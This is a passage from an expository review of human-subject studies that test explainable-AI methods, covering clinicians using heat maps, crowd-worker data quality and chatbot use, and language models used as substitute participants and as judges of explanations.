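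Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, used news articles in place of papers and reviewers. They recruited 275 people through Prolific and excluded four who failed attention checks. The other 271 read short summaries and chose which of three articles each summary came from. Everyone saw the model's matching scores. Some also saw highlights from SHAP, from a program that picks out an article's key sentences, or from one of two methods the researchers designed for this task. These two methods highlighted the article sentences most similar to each summary sentence.

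In the 12 hard questions, all three articles were about the same topic and differed only in details. The highest-scoring article was the right one a third of the time, no better than a random choice.

| What people saw | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and key sentences | 36.7% |
| Scores and the better task-specific highlights | 58.6% |

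All three differences from the scores alone were significant. People with the task-specific highlights were also faster, taking 33 seconds per hard question instead of 42. Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights had helped, even in the groups whose accuracy had fallen.

SHAP shows what affected the model's score, which is of little use when the score is uninformative. In one question about a volcano in Chile, only the right article mentioned rising rivers. The task-specific methods clearly highlighted that passage, but SHAP did not. The test suited the task-specific methods unusually well, however. To make sure that each question had one right answer, the researchers had added a detail from the right article to the summary, and the methods were designed to detect exactly this kind of overlap. Choosing a peer reviewer requires judging expertise, which may not show up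 as similar sentences. Until someone runs the more realistic tests that Chen and Talwalkar were planning, the experiment is stronger evidence against SHAP on this task than for the task-specific methods in peer review.

### Simulated tests before recruiting people

The group also developed a screening test that replaces the human subject with a machine learning model (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*). For each explanation method, the researchers train a separate model on the information a person would see, together with the right answers, and then test it on new cases. If the model for one method does much better than the others, that method's explanations probably contain useful information for the task.

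The researchers compared simulated subjects with groups of 20 Mechanical Turk workers on two tasks. In one, subjects predicted whether increasing a feature would increase a model's output. In the other, they judged whether a model's training data contained an error, in which some high earners' ages had been replaced by the average age.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated subjects correct | People correct |
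|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of a change | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of a change | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Error in the data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Error in the data | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulation correctly identified the better method in both tasks, LIME in the first and SHAP in the second, but it greatly overestimated how well people would do. It also predicted a small advantage for SHAP over no explanation in the first task, where people did no better with SHAP than without an explanation. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a simulated score as a prediction of human performance and recommend considering only large differences.

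Martin and colleagues then tried the method on the purchases from the second fraud study. The simulated analysts' regret was 9.7% without explanations, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME. None of the differences was significant, which matches the result for the real analysts. Martin and colleagues conclude that a simulation could have helped the researchers find better explanations before they recruited anyone. The agreement is weak evidence for this, because in both experiments the intervals were wide enough to include a useful effect.

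A more basic limitation is that the simulated analysts already saw everything the explanation is calculated from, the whole purchase and the score. Guo and colleagues' work on the theoretic value of explanation implies that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing more from the explanation. A simulated analyst can still benefit if the explanation makes a pattern easier to learn from 1,000 examples. But the simulation can't show whether an explanation directs a person's attention to the right place or, as with the real analysts, just takes time to read.

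Simulations may be more useful for trying out new designs. When Martin and colleagues hid the purchase details and left only the score and the six listed features, regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. A much shorter screen with TreeInterpreter might therefore save analysts time, though Martin and colleagues note that this would need testing with real users.

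## Doctors: whether expert subjects settle the matter

Both fraud studies relied on the same three experts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states to find out whether heat maps help clinicians use an accurate AI model and whether they protect clinicians from a biased one.

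### A model that took old age for pneumonia

Each clinician reviewed up to nine vignettes, or written cases, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinician then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

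The first two vignettes included no AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. Of the next six, three included predictions from a standard model and three from a biased one. The Hospitalist reports that in the last vignette, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The researchers built in the bias deliberately. One model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Low bone density is a clue to a patient's age but isn't a sign of pneumonia.

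This flaw was planted, like the snow in the husky test, but here the subjects had to diagnose a patient. The explanation showed the wrong cue, and the clinicians knew enough medicine to recognise it as wrong. If that is enough to make an expert reject bad advice, the biased model should have misled the group with heat maps much less.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in points | 95% interval |
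|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heat maps did not mitigate the harm. The interval rules out a full recovery, but it includes a benefit of 7 points, which would be nearly two thirds of the loss. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so if the true benefit is 2.3 points, a study would need roughly 2,100 clinicians to show that the benefit isn't zero.

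A benefit that small could still matter to a hospital that doesn't know how often its model is biased. If we take the estimates at face value, the AI without heat maps raises average accuracy only if fewer than about 20% of its predictions are biased in this way, compared with about 33% for the AI with heat maps. In the experiment, 50% of the predictions were biased, so the AI lowered average accuracy in both groups.

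### Why the wrong cue didn't give the model away

Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. With the bone density map, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies over bone, work out that the model is inferring the patient's age from the bone, and then discount the prediction. The heat map helps only with the first step, which is still hard on a frontal chest X-ray because the ribs overlap the lungs.

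Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this problem the interpretability gap. A doctor who sees a highlighted area looks for a genuine sign of disease there and, if there is one, assumes that the model used it, though the map shows only where to look. A heat map can therefore make a biased prediction look better supported than it is.

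Medically correct explanations can also do harm. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI support for clinical decisions, they misled people into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong. When the advice was right, explanations full of errors made people do worse. By this logic, the heat maps for the biased model should have helped, because the advice and the cue were both wrong. The small gain is consistent with this, and it may have been small because the error in the cue was too hard to see.

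### Gains for dermatologists and radiologists

Other experiments with doctors have found clearer benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin as melanoma or a harmless mole. To try to close the interpretability gap, the AI system named the features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it found them.

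The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain is equivalent to about half an extra correct image per dermatologist.

However, everyone diagnosed the images first with plain AI and then again with explanations, so some of the gain may be a practice effect, as in the husky test.

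Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 113 US radiologists to two groups. Both groups examined 50 chest X-rays with the help of an AI score, and one group also saw a heat map. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map, a gain of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3).

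The heat maps didn't help radiologists find more disease, since both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The whole gain came from the 43 clear X-rays, where the published averages imply that false alarms fell from about 14 to about 10. That would spare some healthy patients an unnecessary scan.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
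| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Radiologists with heat maps agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This helped overall because the AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays. The difference on wrong predictions may be chance, since there were only about five. Explanations helped experts overrule wrong predictions only in a second experiment, with factory workers, although Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion as if this were true of experts in general.

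Heat maps added just 1.5 points with the standard model in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Senoner and colleagues, apparently referring to that study, suggest that the biased explanations may have reduced clinicians' trust in the good ones. The task may matter too. Finding a lesion depends largely on knowing where to look, which a heat map can show. Choosing between three causes of respiratory failure also depends on the patient's history and blood tests, which a heat map of an X-ray doesn't show.

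But explanations don't help with every imaging task. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

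### The same explanations for lay people and experts

Senoner and colleagues tested experts and lay people on the same task. Forty-eight Siemens factory workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects, using either an AI score alone or the score with a heat map. Mechanical Turk workers later did the same. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the factory workers (3.3 to 12.0) and by 6.3 points for the Mechanical Turk workers (2.8 to 9.7). The share of defects caught rose by about 11 points in both groups.

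Crowd workers would have been a good substitute for experts here, probably because the explanation was easy to check. When a heat map highlights a gap on a circuit board, most people can see that a component is missing. Factory workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% without them.

Skin disease is harder to check. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four displays on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone saw the AI's answer. One group also saw its confidence and nothing more, while the other three saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

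The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

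Written explanations had the largest effect in both columns. They gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer and confidence, because the AI was usually right. If lay people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, written explanations would be worse than none.

The physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in a photograph from hundreds of possible conditions, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI showed its answer and confidence and 17.7 when it gave written explanations, so written explanations helped physicians least, although they had helped lay people most. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the later *Nature Medicine* version, reports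 that clinicians did best with only a prediction. They did on average, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant, and its interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better. This is therefore weak evidence that the effect changes direction between lay people and physicians.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protected them, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had few correct answers to lose. If a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one, accuracy stays the same even though the physician has followed bad advice. The lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could drop much more.

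Because the two tasks weren't comparable, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, and found more deferential people among the students (p = 0.037). But people can meet this definition through ignorance alone. Each participant saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. Someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each one would miss them all about three quarters of the time, and would count as deferential without looking at the AI's answer. Students, who know less than physicians, would miss them all more often. Physicians may well resist bad advice better than students, but counting how often each group switched from its own answer to the AI's wrong one would be better evidence.

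The timing of the explanation also seemed to matter. Xu and colleagues found that showing physicians a written explanation before they made their own diagnosis raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance. Yet after both rounds of decisions, physicians who had seen the AI first were about as accurate as those who had diagnosed first.

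The form of a written explanation can also change its effect on doctors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists performed best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. When the model instead listed possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, the radiologists were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions. Xu and colleagues' poor result for written explanations may therefore apply only to the kind they used.

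### Confidence and trust

Doctors often trust an AI more when it explains itself, whether or not they diagnose more accurately. In a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues with 116 participants, dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system significantly more, when the AI gave explanations than when it did not. The study also examined accuracy, but its abstract reports no gain. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* cites this study as a reason to expect explainable AI in clinics.

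The results on trust are mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In one survey, 70% of pathologists agreed that highlighted areas had increased their trust, but none of these results show that the trust was appropriate.

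Physicians' confidence is a more useful measure when researchers compare it with accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians' confidence rose significantly with heat maps and written explanations but not with the other two displays. However, showing only the AI's answer and confidence score improved accuracy the most. If the study had measured only physicians' confidence, the explanations would have looked like the better choice.

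But physicians who saw written explanations also became better at judging when their own diagnoses were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help in practice because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis may be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist. For lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

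### What doctors add, and what they can't

Doctors can use their own expertise to overrule an AI. Senoner and colleagues' model detected five of the seven X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists detected more than six on average. A study with crowd workers could hardly show whether an explanation preserves the radiologists' advantage, because most crowd workers can't find a lesion on their own.

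But expertise is narrow. The primary care physicians were medical experts but could seldom name a skin disease from a photograph. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians knew what pneumonia looks like but weren't experts on how a neural network goes wrong. More experience may not help either. The 2024 preprint of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports no correlation between dermatologists' experience and their gain from explanations (−0.08, p = 0.55).

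Doctors' time is also scarce, which keeps many studies small. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) carefully separated trust, reliance and performance in testing an AI that estimates fetal age from ultrasound images, but it had only ten sonographers. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated just eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The study it considers most rigorous had 118 participants, none of them experts.

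Even large studies with real doctors usually replace the patient with a proxy. Jabbour and colleagues' vignettes were fairly complete, but a clinician reading one can't examine the patient again, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment works. Xu and colleagues' physicians had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists typically spent about ten seconds on an X-ray, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. Doctors responsible for a real patient might study an explanation more closely, or might be too busy to look at it.

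A hospital could test whether heat maps improve doctors' diagnoses by randomly switching the maps on and off in software it already uses, then comparing the diagnoses with later test results. But it couldn't ethically repeat the most informative part of Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, because that would mean giving doctors a deliberately biased model while they treated real patients.

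## Paid online participants and the language models that stand in for them

Few researchers can recruit hundreds of clinicians, so most test their explanations on students or on people they hire online for a few dollars. These participants can now have a chatbot write their answers, which complicates the research. Some researchers have started using language models instead of participants.

### How a crowd study runs

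The chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues is a fairly typical Mechanical Turk study. Workers could join if they lived in the United States, had completed at least 100 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 95%. They gave consent, answered questions about their age and education, and spent at least 45 seconds on a page about the two chess tactics. Then they practised on up to ten puzzles, took a test of five more, rated nine statements and received a code to claim their pay.

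In a pilot, workers earned a bonus only for test puzzles they solved without any errors, so they had little reason to be careful after their first mistake on a puzzle. In the main study, each mistake instead cost a fifth of the puzzle's bonus.

Crowd studies make it easy to randomly assign large numbers of people to different explanations. Each group should then have about the same share of careless people and quick learners, so a large difference in scores probably comes from the explanation, even if the sample doesn't resemble the general population. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* adds that online studies are quicker and cheaper than laboratory ones, show everyone the same material, and reach more varied people than a typical American college sample.

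Most studies also include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree", and exclude people who fail them. Exclusions can undo the benefit of random assignment if they remove different kinds of people from each group. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 43 to 44% of the test attempts in every group, but the share of people whose attempts were all discarded ranged from 19% with placebo explanations to 32% with useful ones.

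Students usually take part for course credit. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared a student pool with four online platforms. The students cost nothing but took the longest to recruit, and 18% gave only partial responses. Their average age was 18.5, while the average on Prolific was 37.

Researchers can also supervise students in person. In a memory experiment at the University of Geneva, 87.6% of the results from students in the laboratory passed every quality check. *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, which reports the experiment, also covers online tests of students and of paid participants. It concludes that who takes part matters more than whether they do so in a laboratory or online.

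### Missing knowledge and low stakes

Crowd workers may not know enough to do the task. In *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022) got 680 responses when they looked for programmers, but found only 55 people who met their criteria. They used test questions about programming, which is safer than asking people to rate their own skill. In the chess experiment, workers' self-ratings did not correlate with their performance.

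Participants' lack of specialist knowledge mainly makes conclusions about whether explanations help people overrule an AI less reliable. Conclusions about tasks that need only common knowledge still hold. In the circuit board task, for example, heat maps helped crowd workers about as much as factory workers.

Low stakes are a separate problem, and they can affect experts too. In Lai and Tan's experiment, a worker who misjudged a hotel review lost a two-cent bonus. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, they are more careful with an email to their boss than when judging the sentiment of a tweet.

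Paid online participants have little at stake, so it is hard to estimate from their behavior how often people would follow wrong advice at work, or how long they would spend on an explanation. A finding that participants can use an explanation is more reliable, because people who manage it for a few cents could probably manage it when more depends on the answer. If they fail, we can't tell whether the explanation was useless or they didn't try.

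### Inattention and experience

Suppose an explanation raises the accuracy of everyone who reads it by 10 points, but a share q of the participants in each group click at random. The experiment will measure an average gain of 10 × (1 − q) points. Inattention therefore casts the most doubt on findings that an explanation had no effect or that two explanations were equally good, while a finding of a clear gain usually still holds.

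Douglas and colleagues measured how often people passed attention checks, followed instructions, remembered what they had read and worked slowly enough to read the questions. They divided each platform's cost by its number of good respondents. A good respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk, though participants on both received $0.96. With the platforms' fees included, these figures imply that about 66% of Prolific participants and 26% of Mechanical Turk workers were good respondents.

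If everyone else clicked at random, the 10-point gain would shrink to 6.6 points on Prolific and 2.6 on Mechanical Turk. Researchers would need about six times as many participants on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific to detect the gain as reliably. This calculation is pessimistic because people who fail a strict quality test may still try on some questions.

Requiring a high approval rate doesn't solve the problem of careless workers. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that universities usually expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless workers can keep a good record.

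Other comparisons also favour Prolific, but less clearly. *The Experimenters' Dilemma (2021)* found that Prolific data were nearly as free of noise as laboratory data, but that samples from both Prolific and Mechanical Turk had low power to support conclusions. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms (2025)* describes rating tests repeated five times on each platform with new participants. Average ratings of the video conditions correlated at 0.96 between the platforms, although the Mechanical Turk workers had passed earlier checks and Prolific participants were harsher about videos that froze. So even when individual answers are noisy, averages can be stable enough to compare conditions.

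Correlations between questionnaire answers are less reliable. Participants who tick "agree" for everything will make satisfaction and trust look related. Douglas and colleagues cite research in which low-quality respondents strengthened correlations or reversed their direction.

The usual requirement of 100 completed tasks also selects people who have taken part in many experiments. They may recognise attention checks, guess that a study is about trust in AI, and give the answers they think the researchers want. This is mainly a problem for ratings and for questions that people answer both before and after an explanation, as in the husky test. Accuracy is less vulnerable, because guessing the purpose of a study doesn't help participants estimate how much fat a meal contains. But participants who expect planted mistakes may overrule the AI more often than they would at work.

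*Motivated Reasoning and Blame (2020)* acknowledges this concern about online samples but reports that their answers closely resemble those from more representative samples. This is weak reassurance, since people in a representative sample can also guess the study's purpose.

### Twenty of 22 reliance studies used non-experts

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions, not just their opinions. They found 22, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The studies averaged 309 participants, so most had enough people. But nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. In half of the studies, the researchers acknowledged the limitations of testing lay people on such tasks.

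According to the review, these experiments may not represent real decisions because the participants have little knowledge, little at stake and perhaps little motivation. The methods it lists as having no effect on appropriate reliance include explanations based on features and on similar examples. Low stakes and inattention undermine findings of no effect the most, so these findings are weak evidence about how professionals would respond.

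In 20 of the studies, people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Researchers can use these before-and-after answers to calculate two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first resisted the AI's wrong answer. If someone starts out wrong on 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches on 12 of them, their relative AI reliance is 60%. Unlike simple agreement, this measure excludes cases where the person already had the AI's answer.

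These measures still depend on the sample. A participant who guesses will sometimes be right by luck, and then has no good reason to keep the answer when the AI disagrees. Low relative self-reliance may therefore only reflect guessing. The two-step procedure also makes it easier for participants to tell that the researchers are interested in whether they switch answers.

### Answers written by a chatbot

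Chatbots can pass ordinary attention checks and write plausible answers to open questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites an early estimate that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. In another online survey, 34% of participants admitted using one.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. The researchers flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. This method didn't work for the group that had pasting disabled, so the researchers inspected that group's answers and recordings instead.

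| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the differences within Prolific, where 8% is only four people, so we can't tell whether the request worked. On Mechanical Turk, disabling pasting probably reduced the use of AI, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

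Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and some people may have used it only to correct their grammar. Coordinated fraud may also account for part of the Mechanical Turk figure, since 41% of the workers in the five-minute version had closely related internet addresses.

Of the suspected AI users, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Leading chatbots answered it correctly, so these participants had probably used a chatbot to write the long answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A fluent written answer is therefore no longer good evidence that a participant paid attention.

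In studies of explanations, participants' written accounts of how an AI works are the measure most vulnerable to chatbot use. The husky test is well known, so a chatbot might name the snow because its training data described the experiment, even if the participant never looked at the heat map. If participants also use a chatbot to make their decisions, groups shown different explanations will tend to give similar answers, which could hide a real benefit. The Mechanical Turk experiments on apartments, meals, hotel reviews and beer reviews avoided this problem because they took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

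An AI agent that controls a web browser could complete a whole survey without pasting any text. Xu and Malkin found no sign of such agents among their participants, but the agents became generally available only later, so the 2025 figures may be out of date. When Xu and Malkin tested agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. They therefore recommend asking directly about AI use, as well as recording keystrokes.

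### Fourteen language models take five human studies

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, deliberately replaced people with multimodal language models, which accept text and images. They asked 14 models to act as participants in versions of five published studies, then checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

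ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of explanations and d is the difference between an explanation's rank among people and its rank for the model. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

| Task in the human study | Models with a positive correlation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a rule about blood alcohol from explained examples | 13 of 14 | 0.71 |
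| Judge whether someone earns over $50,000, with or without AI help | 14 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Say how likely they are to see a recommended film | 14 of 14 | 0.76 |
| Improve a diabetes model by editing its training data | 12 of 14 | 0.57 |
| Say whether they would follow advice for getting a loan | 14 of 14 | 0.51 |

The positive results are less impressive than they look because the learning, income and diabetes studies each compared only three conditions. Of the six possible orders of three conditions, one gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1, so a random order has a 50% chance of a positive correlation. The models did better than that overall, but their results are not independent, since many of the models probably learned from similar text.

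A correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places, possibly the best and the second best. In the income study, people did best with similar examples, next best with no AI, and worst with feature attributions. Only four models reproduced this order, while nine had a correlation of 0.5. A developer who relied on one of those nine could have chosen the wrong explanation. The study also had no group that received AI advice without explanations, so its ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

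For the loan study, Kenny and colleagues had to write new advice because the original materials were unavailable, so they could not compare the models with people's ratings of the same advice. They tested only whether the models were less willing to follow advice that required larger changes, as people had been.

### Where the substitutes failed

The models did worst on the diabetes task. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals used information about the data, about the model, or both, and did best with both. For two Claude models, the order of the three conditions had a correlation of −0.5 with the human order. Kenny and colleagues examined the fourth of five attempts in 420 runs and found that only 40 beat the best previous accuracy. In 21% of the attempts, the language model's reasoning contradicted the numbers or rules it had received.

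The language models also failed as substitutes on the human income study's second task, guessing someone's profession from a short biography. They were already so accurate without help that explanations could barely improve their performance. Kenny and colleagues moved this task out of their main results, which is reasonable if the aim is to find suitable tasks for substitutes but makes the average agreement look better.

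Newer models were not consistently better substitutes for human participants. GPT-5 mini had the highest average correlation (0.88), ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61). A model that is better at the task may be less like the people it replaces.

### Is the order of the averages enough?

Kenny and colleagues argue that a model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the amounts by which the model's averages differ from them. The model is certain to preserve the order if

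|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Suppose people score 64 with examples and 60 with feature attributions. A language model that scores 25 points higher than people with both will get 89 and 85, which keeps the same order. But feature attributions are lists of numbers, which language models may use more easily than people do. If the model scores 25 points higher with examples and 31 points higher with feature attributions, it will get 89 and 91, which reverses the order.

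Across 26 comparisons, language models agreed with people more often when the difference between people's averages was larger (a correlation of 0.54). The models therefore seem least reliable as substitutes when differences are small, which is when human studies need the most participants and a substitute would save the most money.

The ranking of conditions by human scores may be wrong. In the blood alcohol study, people averaged 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Kenny and colleagues treat such averages as exact, though they note that not every difference was statistically significant. If two conditions differ only by chance, matching their order doesn't make a model a better stand-in for people.

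Even a correct ranking leaves out information a developer needs. An explanation that raises accuracy by half a point and one that raises it by ten both rank above no explanation, but the first may not be worth the reading time. A ranking by overall accuracy also doesn't show whether people have become more likely to accept wrong advice. Repeated answers from one model vary, as people's answers do, but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the model reproduces the differences between people.

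### Could the models have read the studies?

All five human studies were public before Kenny and colleagues ran their tests, and the film study dates from 2000. A model might therefore give the expected answer because its training data described the result.

Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reproduce the average rating of each film explanation. Its answers correlated only weakly with the published ratings (0.21), so they concluded that memorisation was unlikely to be a problem. But they tested only one older model on one study. A model can also fail to reproduce the exact ratings and still reproduce the finding that people liked explanations based on similar viewers.

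For the learning task, they replaced the blood alcohol formula with invented data and unnamed features. This stops a model from answering the test questions from memory, but the model could still draw on the published finding that counterfactuals helped people learn. They argue that memorised answers would raise accuracy equally in every condition and so wouldn't change how the conditions rank. That is plausible for answers to individual questions, but a memorised conclusion from the study could change the ranking directly.

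A stronger test would use unpublished human experiments. Researchers could record the models' rankings before running the experiment on people, then compare the two. They should include some experiments with surprising results, because a model can often match an expected result by guessing what researchers hoped to find. Kenny and colleagues recommend substitutes only as a complement to human studies, for example to decide which explanations to test on people. Current evidence supports this cautious use, especially when several models agree on a large difference.

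### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate an explanation directly, without doing the task. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other methods. The model played a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step).

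To check the language model judge's ratings, the researchers recruited 48 people on Prolific. The main comparison used four text explanations, all from one case about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. The people and the judge rated each explanation on eight qualities, and the judge's 32 average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.693.

This figure can make the judge look better at comparing explanations than it is. Suppose people and a judge give these ratings to two explanations:

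| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Explanation B, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| Explanation A, actionability | 2 | 3 |
| Explanation B, actionability | 3 | 2 |

The correlation over all four pairs is 0.6, although the judge prefers the wrong explanation on both qualities. It is positive only because the participants and the judge both rate clarity higher than actionability.

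Calculating a separate correlation for each quality avoids this problem, but each correlation then depends on only four explanations. The correlations were 1 for simplicity, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. People and the judge therefore ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders on actionability, the quality closest to decision-making.

Across the whole collection, the judge rated counterfactuals the most actionable type of explanation. But according to one counterfactual, a customer who was likely to stay would be likely to leave if, among other changes, her total charges rose from 221 to 8,285, which a manager could hardly use. Four explanations are too few to show that the judge generally gets actionability wrong, but they don't support using it to choose actionable explanations.

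The faithfulness ratings are also hard to interpret. Neither the judge nor the participants could see what the predictive model computed, so their agreement (0.8) is better evidence of how plausible the explanations seemed than of how faithful they were. In a larger test, the judge's ratings had almost no correlation with the results of a deletion test (−0.13), though they correlated strongly with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input. The judge also knew which method had produced each explanation, and may have rated SHAP highly because of its reputation. The researchers could test this by swapping the method names.

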